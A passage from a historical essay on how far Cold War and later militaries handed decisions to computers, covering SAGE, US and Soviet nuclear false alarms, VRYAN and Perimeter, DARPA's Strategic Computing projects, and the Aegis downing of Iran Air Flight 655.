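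But the Air Force automated the rest because bombers had become much faster, not because machines had better judgement. It was still handling radar reports in nearly the same way as in the Second World War. A computer that tracked each aircraft slightly worse than a good clerk would probably still have been worth having, as long as it could keep up with all of them at once.

Accounts differ on who assigned the interceptors. Popular Electronics (1956) said that the computer would determine the best assignments and direct the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists also lists assigning targets among the manual jobs that SAGE's data processing replaced. The designers' account is better evidence on who made the final decision. The conflict may come from confusing the calculation of an assignment with the order to carry it out. None of these accounts shows how often an officer rejected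 the obvious choice on his screen.

The officer also depended on the computer for nearly everything he knew about the battle. More than a hundred people worked in a direction centre, most of them at consoles that showed a filtered picture of the sector. They could request other displays, but otherwise they were like the captain who sees only a labelled symbol.

According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963. The United States later built the Safeguard system to shoot missiles down, but for most of the Cold War, computers were mainly used against a missile attack to warn the people who had to decide whether to retaliate.

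### Better sensors and more time to decide

Nuclear-warning machines improved considerably between 1960 and 1980. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the early radars in the far north gave about 15 minutes of warning. In October 1960, one in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and produced a false report of a missile attack. Satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines later increased the warning time to 25–30 minutes. In this case, better machines gave people more time to think, contrary to Wiener's argument that fast machines act too quickly for people to supervise them.

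Submarines took away much of that time because they could fire from close to the coast. In October 1979 a radar wrongly reported such a launch off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

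By then the data went to NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Pentagon, to a reserve command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. When something looked suspicious, duty officers at these posts held a telephone conference. If it still looked threatening, a second conference brought in senior commanders, and a third would have brought in the president.

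In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Four alarms reached the second level and none reached the third. A program set to retaliate at the first level would have launched a nuclear attack almost twice a week, and one set to wait for the second level would have launched four in eighteen months. Nobody proposed such a crude rule, but the false alarms show why better sensors did not bring machines any closer to having launch authority. Sensors sensitive enough to catch every real missile also detected many things that were not missiles.

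### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews also went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. After about six minutes, satellites had still not confirmed a launch, and American leaders decided not to retaliate. According to the group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, there was reason to doubt the warning because tension with Moscow was low and radar sites had detected no missiles.

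Software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live displays. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) also attributes the failure to test data. NORAD afterwards moved its testing to a separate $16 million site.

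The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call President Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no missiles.

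The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this false alarm to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, because the June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November. On either date, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back until evidence from other sensors changed his mind. The incident is therefore a poor example of human judgement overruling a machine.

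### The failed chip of June 1980

On 3 June 1980 a SAC screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Hart and Goldwater reported that SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, but a few minutes later it showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screen showed missiles too.

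Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They had three grounds:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig has reconstructed the night minute by minute on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). At one point a screen indicated that 220 missiles had already landed, which the officers could tell was false because they were still alive. NORAD gave an "all clear" about three minutes after the first false reading, but the alarm lasted 33 minutes.

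The cause was a faulty chip that cost about 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent out test messages to check that its lines were working. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own analysis was correct throughout, but its staff had no screen showing what the other posts were receiving. Three days later they ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

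Defence Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable mistake. Hart and Goldwater agreed, pointing out that only people could order any action. They said that starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution because the planes would have had only minutes to escape. Sending them to attack would have required many more steps and the approval of senior leaders.

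Podvig was less reassured. The officers could see that the satellites and radars showed nothing, yet they kept following their checklists because of a screen full of random numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer even called a second-level conference after everybody had agreed that the alarm was false. Hart and Goldwater explained the conference as a way to end the incident and inform everyone, but it also triggered the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. Hart and Goldwater placed the take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. In Podvig's timeline, it came after earlier assurances but three minutes before NORAD's final formal notice.

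SAC's standing orders told the duty officer to alert the bombers upon *any* indication of an attack. A person still gave the alert, but his orders were to respond to the display without judging whether it was right. After the June alarms, SAC told him to compare, under most conditions, NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, and NORAD's commander took over the release of all outgoing warnings. People regained some control because the equipment had proved unreliable, so the case does not show that an army will take a decision back from a machine that works well.

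The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same false alarm could have turned out much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, worried more about war plans, which in the late 1970s came to include the option of retaliating while enemy missiles were still in the air. He thought this weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation. The president still made the decision, but he might have only a few minutes. War planners created this time pressure, and they would have done so even without smarter computers.

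### Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes how computers at a command centre outside Moscow reported five incoming missiles while Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. By his later account, he had about five minutes to decide. He reported the warning as a false alarm because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars did not confirm its warning. Sunlight reflecting off clouds probably caused the alarm.

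Petrov, a Soviet officer, had the job of assessing the missile warning and reporting it to his superiors, who would still have had to decide what to do. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the popular version, which goes too far in claiming that only his doubt stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. He did have real influence, because if he had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had very little time and a much more frightening choice.

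Petrov reasoned mainly from how an enemy would behave, which the warning program did not consider. A programmer could have added a rule to ignore any attack of fewer than, say, twenty missiles, but an enemy who learned of the rule could have aimed nineteen at the Soviet leadership. Petrov's reasoning also would not have worked against the American false alarms, which showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. American officers needed independent sensors more than insight into Soviet strategy.

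### VRYAN and the fear of a first strike

The Soviet Union also used a computer to assess whether the West might attack first. The program was called VRYAN, after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, and The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates it to 1979. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began Operation RYaN, in which its officers abroad looked for signs that NATO was preparing to strike.

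The Soviet computer model VRYAN combined more than 40,000 weighted pieces of information. It was meant to measure the balance of power and warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified, according to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence. The US government declassified the report in 2015. The model reportedly gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its operators considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and in serious danger at 40, and by 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

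VRYAN was designed on the assumption that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. A weak Soviet economy could therefore lower the score and make war look closer, even if nobody in Washington intended to attack. This was much the same fault that Wiener feared in the scoring of war games, although VRYAN was not a learning machine. Its information may also have been poor. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers at KGB stations felt obliged to send alarming reports even when they did not believe them.

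The model's influence on Soviet leaders is hard to judge. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's conclusion that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare. Yet The National Interest's *In 1983, Russia and America Came to the Brink* notes that American intelligence agencies had concluded in 1984 that those leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, found it more likely that the fear was real.

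Documents from the National Security Archive (2018) show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in the autumn of 1983, though the archive stresses how little Soviet evidence is available. Historians still disagree about the war scare, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Even if the fear was real, VRYAN may not have caused it, since leaders who already expected an attack may have asked for a program to measure how close it was. The danger of VRYAN, which never had authority to launch anything, was that it gave frightened people a number that seemed objective.

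### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

Soviet leaders also feared that a sudden strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which came into service in 1985 according to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. Combining his account with that of IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* gives roughly this sequence:

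1. Senior officials switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the flashes, ground shocks and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If there are signs of an attack, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If a link still works and no further signs appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, the system gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.
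5. If they decide to retaliate, special rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter needs little machine intelligence at any step, because it only has to recognise explosions and notice a dead communication line. It also transfers formal authority from one group of people to another, which the usual scales of automation do not include. The decision might pass from the General Staff to a 25-year-old officer who knows only that bombs have gone off and Moscow is not answering. Blair was uneasy about this combination of a few people and so much automation.

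Accounts differ on how much choice the officers would have. Beudot says three of them would be in the bunker but describes Perimeter as receiving an order to fire. In the IEEE Spectrum article, whoever is on duty makes the choice. West Hawaii Today (2012) similarly describes a handful of duty officers in an article about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system. The journalist David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership rejected it. Much of what outsiders know comes from the memories of people like Yarynich, and Russia has not released the records that could confirm it.

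If Hoffman's report is correct, it is good evidence against the idea that delegation is unavoidable. The designers could have fully automated the system without a smarter machine, by wiring the sensors to the command rockets. The Soviet Union faced a powerful enemy and seriously feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war, but it still left the last step to people.

The purpose of Perimeter is also in dispute. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, as saying that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if he died. On this account, automating part of the response gave people more time to make the main decision. Perimeter could restrain leaders in secret, but it could deter the United States only if the Americans knew about it. Yarynich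 called the secrecy "utter stupidity". The National Security Archive thinks that Perimeter may have remained operational until the early 1990s, while the IEEE Spectrum article repeats claims that it is still active.

### Who may order a nuclear strike now

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and gave neither country a way to inspect the other's systems. A month later Biden signed the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which makes it policy that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The act does not forbid using AI to interpret sensor data or suggest options.

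This leaves open the problem that Podvig raised a year before the statement. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, wanted AI kept out of nuclear decisions, and Podvig pointed out in response that people already make these decisions using information that computers have processed. An officer who could not dismiss a screen of random numbers in 1980 might find it even harder to dismiss an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. NORAD could not settle the matter by telephone either if its own staff did not know how the system had reached its answer.

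In September 2026 the United States proposed a mechanism for it and China to warn each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security. This could help contain a false alarm, but it would not change who may order a launch. The following month Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was taking on more military work at the expense of human judgement, including in the nuclear domain (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state has announced that a machine may order a strike on its own.

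## DARPA's expert systems for pilots and commanders, 1983 to 1993

Cold War warning computers could report a missile attack but could not judge whether an attack was plausible. In 1983 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, set out to build machines that could see, understand speech, plan and reason. It called the programme Strategic Computing and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The fullest account is *Strategic Computing*, by Roland and Shiman (2002). DARPA commissioned the book, stopped funding it before it was finished, and never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its files. They relied heavily on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept at home.

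DARPA was willing to pay for machines that made decisions long before anyone could build them, so this case helps to show whether demand alone is enough to move decisions to machines.

### Three applications to sell to Congress

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve the whole chain of computer technology. He expected better chips to lead to faster computers, then to better artificial intelligence, and finally to military uses. He thought nobody could predict those uses, and compared asking for predictions to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find.

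DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was sure that Congress would not pay for an expedition of this kind. In the autumn of 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had a new colleague, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around three applications, one for each service:

- The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, a program to help a fighter pilot with everything from engine faults to tactics.
- The Navy would get a battle-management system to help commanders follow a campaign and plan their next moves.
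- The Army would get the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would drive itself across country, look at a target and report back.

All three depended on expert systems, which were also attracting companies at the time. Kahn helped choose the machines rather than simply taking requests from the services. He first proposed an underwater vehicle, partly because the sea has few obstacles. The Navy already had secret research in that field, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the Army.

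Fear of Japanese competition helped win support for the plan. Japan had announced its own project to build intelligent computers, the Fifth Generation, and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum warned Congress that the United States was about to lose the technology. Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA should spend much more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. But Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought its researchers were far behind. Competition can therefore increase funding even when the rival's lead is imagined.

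Some computer experts had doubts about the plan. Robert Everett, a designer of SAGE, sat on a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the defence department. The panel endorsed the applications, but Everett dissented in part. He thought the armed forces needed "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve" more than extra computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led IBM's work on the software for its System/360 computers, feared that the plan would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not yet ready to be solved.

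Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility feared instead that the plan would work. Its members expected the Army's reconnaissance vehicle to become a robot tank, and asked how it would recognise friendly troops or children in its path.

### The Pilot's Associate

A fighter pilot has to fly the aircraft, watch its instruments, keep track of the enemy and decide what to do, often within seconds. The Pilot's Associate divided this work among five cooperating expert systems. One planned the mission and revised the plan, another checked the aircraft's systems, a third assessed the situation outside, and a fourth worked out tactics. The fifth communicated with the pilot, who was supposed to be able to give it spoken orders while his hands were busy.

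These programs would have taken over much of the analysis and recommended what to do. According to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020), Saul Amarel, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1985, distinguished machines that would take primary responsibility for a task from machines that would advise a person. He put the land vehicle in the first group and the Pilot's Associate in the second. The pilot would remain in command, and so would decide whether to accept a new route, how to manoeuvre and whether to attack. The planned set of about fifty spoken commands included "Fire!", which also suggests that shooting would remain the pilot's decision.

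The Air Force wanted the system badly enough to take over much of the planning. In February 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies added their own money because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next generation of fighters.

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation. According to the Good Science Project, which studies how research is funded and managed, the program found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, wrote a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action, and deployed flares, which draw heat-seeking missiles away. The program therefore took some actions itself, but the pilot still made the more consequential choice of how to evade.

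The program took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. At that speed, a warning that ought to take five seconds would have taken thirty on average, and the missile might have arrived by then. This was the opposite of Wiener's worry that machines would act before their operators could follow them.

Nobody involved regarded this as a failure. Some of the software ran on slow computers, and DARPA expected faster ones within a few years. After the demonstration, the Air Force asked for a version that could fly missions within three years. In a second demonstration in November 1989, some of the programs ran on faster machines and worked from less perfect sensor data.

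Contradictory advice turned out to be a harder problem than speed. Each of the five expert systems had its own objective, so one might recommend a course that saved fuel while another recommended a hard turn. Lockheed's engineers built a "plan and goal graph" to help the program infer the pilot's intentions and fit its advice to them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they were trying to raise *α*, the fit between the subordinate's preferences and the superior's, which needs to be very good when a pilot has no time to check advice.

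The program also could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres by other aircraft or predict the positions that would result. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, the Air Force officers who were the project's chief engineer and manager, wrote in 1991 that the project "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They said the missing technology included reasoning under uncertainty and modelling the pilot, and that engineers lacked methods for checking that such a system worked correctly. The Air Force never put the Pilot's Associate into service.

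The failure supports the weakest version of the claim fairly well. The customer was keen, the contractors were paying part of the bill, and the pilot would have kept the important decisions, but the machine still was not adopted because it was not good enough at the job.

### A vehicle that could not recognise a road

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the only one of the three original applications meant to act without a person in charge of each step. The 1983 plan called for it to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply rules 7,000 times a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vision system needed a computer hundreds or thousands of times faster than typical computers.

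The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about three metres high with a camera on top. In its first version, it found its way in four steps:

1. A program enhanced the camera's picture and looked for the edges of the road.
2. From the edges it calculated a series of points along the centre of the road.
3. A second program compared these points with those from earlier pictures. If they looked unreliable, it substituted a path based on stored data.
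4. A control program steered the vehicle along the chosen path.

In May 1985 DARPA's autonomous vehicle covered a course of 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It used vision to drive 870 metres of the course and stored data for the rest. DARPA claimed that no earlier autonomous vehicle had gone even a hundredth as fast.

After that the engineers discovered how much a human driver does without noticing, and how brittle their program was. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and dirt carried onto the tarmac by other vehicles all caused errors, as did the low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the road surface. One road-finding method calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. Its replacement worked only on flat ground, the next one failed on curves, and a fourth ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

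The engineers also had to prepare for frequent public demonstrations, which encouraged them to focus on passing the next test instead of solving the general problem. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the test road but not in a car park. The vehicle still improved. In the summer of 1987 it chose its own route across open country, using a digital map and its sensors, and drove around gullies, bushes and rocks. That November it averaged 14 km/h on the road and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h.

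DARPA abandoned the development schedule the same month and cancelled the project in April 1988. The first phase had cost over $13 million. The Army had shown little interest because it had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer unfairly judged the research vehicle as a weapon, complaining that it was huge, slow and painted white.

The Air Force and the Navy were keen on programs that would help their officers, and the Army supported one too. But the Army was indifferent to the machine that would have taken primary responsibility, which DARPA sponsored without having a customer for it. This suggests that the limits of the technology were not the only reason the armed forces didn't hand decisions to machines.

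DARPA itself was prepared to go further. In 1986 it hired seven teams of contractors to work on "smart weapons", including a pilotless aircraft that would fly deep into enemy territory and release bombs, some of which would find their own targets. Software would then have made a decision about killing that people had made before, which is close to what the worried computer professionals had predicted. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never produced such autonomous weapons. In this part of the effort, the limit does seem to have been what the machines could do.

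Politicians were less willing to hand decisions to machines. At a Senate hearing on missile defence, which became a separate project, Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden pressed Cooper on whether the president would have time to make an informed decision before a defensive system fired at rising Soviet missiles. Cooper called the question hypothetical. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want the system in the hands of a man like Cooper.

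Budget cuts are an alternative explanation for the disappointing results. Congress cut DARPA's budget at the end of 1985, and more general spending cuts followed. The computing office's budget for artificial intelligence and robotics then fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. But this later cut was made partly because Jacob Schwartz, who had replaced Amarel, thought the field lacked the necessary ideas and that more money would not supply them. He compared pursuing machine intelligence to trying to row to the moon, which would be impossible however many rowers were added.

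### Learning to steer from a human driver

DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon University to build a smaller test vehicle, a converted van called Navlab. Dean Pomerleau, a student there, used it to try a different approach. His program ALVINN, first described in 1989, was a neural network, a learning system made of simple connected units.

The best-known version of ALVINN took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. Each pixel fed a handful of intermediate units, which fed 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. At first the connections had arbitrary strengths, so the steering was useless. A person then drove for a few minutes while the computer compared the network's steering with the driver's. After each comparison, it adjusted the connections slightly to reduce the difference.

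A competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the network would get no examples of how to recover after drifting towards the edge. Pomerleau solved this by shifting and rotating the camera pictures, as if the van had gone off course, and pairing each altered picture with the steering that would bring it back.

Programmers did not have to write a separate rule for glittering pebbles or patched asphalt, because the network could adjust to them if they appeared in the pictures it trained on. But it learned only the kind of road in those pictures, and a road with different markings or width could require new training. The network kept the vehicle on the road but did not choose a route.

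A later Navlab, built on an Army utility vehicle and using neural networks, reached 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) on the highway. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. The Army backed research on unmanned ground vehicles from 1991, partly because steering had improved. The Gulf War had also drawn attention to smart weapons and pilotless aircraft, and the new project had an explicit military purpose from the start.

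### What the Pacific Fleet's computer did

The battle management software reached its users sooner because DARPA and the Navy developed it near them. In 1985 they installed computers in a room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The machines received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect its operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it.

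The most useful program was FRESH, short for Force Requirements Expert System. It monitored how ready the fleet's ships were and helped staff allocate them. If a destroyer broke down on its way to an exercise, the staff had to find a replacement that had the right equipment, could arrive in time and could be spared from other operations. FRESH could search the fleet for such a ship far faster than people could. Officers typed their questions in ordinary English, and by August 1986 the program that interpreted them recognised about 5,000 words, including ships' names and naval terms.

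By 1987 FRESH took 90 minutes to do work that usually took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was routinely using it to monitor its ships in the Pacific. This result is more convincing than most laboratory figures because the program ran on the fleet's own data. But it measures only speed. We can't tell from it whether FRESH picked better ships than the staff would have, or how often officers rejected its suggestions.

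CASES, the Capabilities Assessment Expert System, was designed to compare the strength of American and hostile forces. Work on it began in August 1987, nearly a year late. Three more programs were to simulate campaigns, draw up operational plans and help with strategy for a whole theatre of war. Roland and Shiman write that battle management gave the Navy two expert systems for planning and analysis, but they don't name the systems. FRESH was almost certainly one, and CASES may have been the other.

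Formal authority stayed with the officers, who still assigned the ships. Nobody proposed letting FRESH order a ship to sea. Effective control is harder to assess. An officer who received the program's shortlist would have seen fewer of the reports behind the answer than staff who spent fifteen hours doing the work by hand. But the program saved more than thirteen hours, so the officer had plenty of time to question the result. SAGE's operators and NORAD's duty officers never had that time.

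A related program went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. It identified possible threats to the ships around the carrier and recommended responses. The Navy found it promising, although it could not keep up with events. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who built it had no security clearance, so they developed it with invented data. Twice a year they sent a new version to a naval laboratory, which added the secret facts and rules, then removed them before sending the program back. People can in principle inspect an expert system's rules, but the researchers, who understood this software best, were not allowed to see the secret ones.

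The Army also wanted help with planning. It shared the cost of a program that was supposed to cut the time needed to prepare a corps's battle plan from three days to two hours, and soldiers at Fort Lewis in Washington state gave an early prototype enthusiastic reviews. During the same years, the Army had almost no interest in the land vehicle.

Part of the reason is that a planning program receives information people have already put into words and numbers, such as a ship's name, its position and the date of its next repair. The vehicle had to work out that a grey strip in a picture was a road, and the Pilot's Associate had to infer from sensor readings what an enemy pilot was doing. Errors in a plan are also easier to catch, because a person can read it before anything moves. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that automation will do better in logistics and administration than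 in command during battle.

### DART and the Gulf War

DARPA's most celebrated success was in transport planning for the Gulf War of 1991. To send an army overseas, planners keep a huge list of units and cargo, showing where each one starts, where it is going and when it is needed. A single change can disrupt the rest of the plan. If a tank battalion leaves a week earlier, it may take the ships meant to carry another unit's ammunition.

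The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, let planners edit this list on a screen and test whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything on time. If they could not, the planners changed the dates, the order or the means of transport and ran the test again. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods. Staff and commanders still decided which units the war required and which should go first.

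The textbook also repeats DARPA's claim that DART more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in artificial intelligence. Roland and Shiman report a smaller claim, that DART "is said to" have done enough in the war to justify all the spending on artificial intelligence under Strategic Computing, but they name no source. The two claims cover very different sums, and neither comes with a calculation.

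A proper estimate would compare the actual deployment with what planners would have managed without DART, and price the difference in ships, aircraft and time. It would also separate the contribution of artificial intelligence from that of a good database and a clear screen, which probably helped a great deal on their own. The war cost roughly $60 billion, so a saving of several hundred million dollars is conceivable. But the claim came from DARPA, which had paid for the research and needed to defend its budget, so it is better evidence that DARPA was pleased with DART than that DART repaid the money.

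The saving in planning time is easier to believe, and it did not require planners to give up the final decision. They had hours to examine a transport schedule and could reject it. Patriot missile crews in the same war had seconds, and their system could fire automatically.

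## The Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, 1988 to 2003

In the early 1980s the US Navy and the US Army each introduced an air-defence system that could fire missiles without a person's approval. The Navy put Aegis on cruisers, and the Army mounted Patriot on trucks. Both systems later shot down aircraft that posed no threat. The computer's data were correct in the Navy's accident but the crew believed something different, while the Army's two accidents involved crews who accepted the computer's errors.

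Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. It tracks aircraft and ships, helps to classify them and matches weapons to targets. P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009) lists four operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decide what to shoot at and when. In "automatic special" mode, they set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to carry them out. In automatic mode, the crew still see the data, but the system operates without them. In "casualty" mode, the computer does whatever its program rates as best for saving the ship. Officers choose the mode, so the same equipment can advise the crew or fire by itself at different times on the same day. According to Singer, the USS *Vincennes* was in semi-automatic mode, which gives the computer the least authority, on the day it shot down an airliner.

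### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian waters. At 10:17 a.m. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield, and flew towards the ship. The ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About four minutes after it appeared on radar, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

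Investigators could compare the crew's reports with data from the ship's recorders. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* gives the findings on height, speed and route. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* also covers the identification signals, which an aircraft sends automatically in response to a radar signal.

| | What the data showed | What the crew believed |
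|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending, possibly to attack |
| Speed | Slow | That of a fighter |
| Identification signal | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | A civilian air corridor | A possible attack on the ship |

The nearby frigate USS *Sides* did not have Aegis, but its crew judged the aircraft harmless and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

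Rogers clearly made this decision himself. He had full authority and gave the order, but he relied on what his staff told him about the aircraft. Singer describes it as a case where nobody dared to challenge the computer. That is hard to reconcile with the recordings, because a crew that trusted the computer's height readings would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed human error under stress. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that Aegis was at fault. Investigators also suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously ignore or reinterpret whatever doesn't fit. Admiral William Crowe, the head of the armed forces, defended Rogers, saying he never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the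 fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By that standard, an unidentified aircraft is a target until somebody shows otherwise, and four minutes is very little time to do that. The inquiry faulted one officer for passing on information without checking it properly. The endorsements attached to Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure.

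### The missing altitude indicator

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks for the cause much earlier, when the company RCA was building Aegis. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he points out that the official report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

In the mid-1970s, an RCA engineer named Matt Jaffe wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, experience that few of his colleagues had. He screamed at his boss over the indicator but lost the argument. Without it, an operator who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to subtract one altitude reading from a later one, in his head or on paper, during a battle.

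RCA developed Aegis by the waterfall method, in which designers fix the requirements at the start, then build, test and deliver the system. Sailors who try it at the end may find a serious fault, but by then it is expensive to change anything basic. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements was a single meeting of a few hours. The sea tests were not much help either, because crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks.

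Software may explain the false report of a descent in another way. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number. The *Vincennes* tracked the airliner as 4474, and the *Sides* had entered it as 4131. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway, Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to the second number. By the time the crew asked about 4474 moments later, the computer had given that number to an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The display gave no warning of the change. Alternatively, somebody may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for its height.

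Ding's argument about the aircraft's altitude is convincing, but it does less to explain why the crew reported a military identification signal, an error that a better altitude display would not have corrected. Stress and expectation still seem necessary to explain why several mistakes all suggested an attack. The crew of the *Sides*, who were not in the gun battle, judged the aircraft correctly.

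There is no evidence that an automatic mode would have spared Flight 655. It would have needed a rule for aircraft that leave a shared airfield and fly towards a warship in combat, and recognising an airliner is harder than measuring its height correctly. A navy could nevertheless conclude from this accident that the computer should have had more authority, because its data were more accurate than the crew's beliefs.

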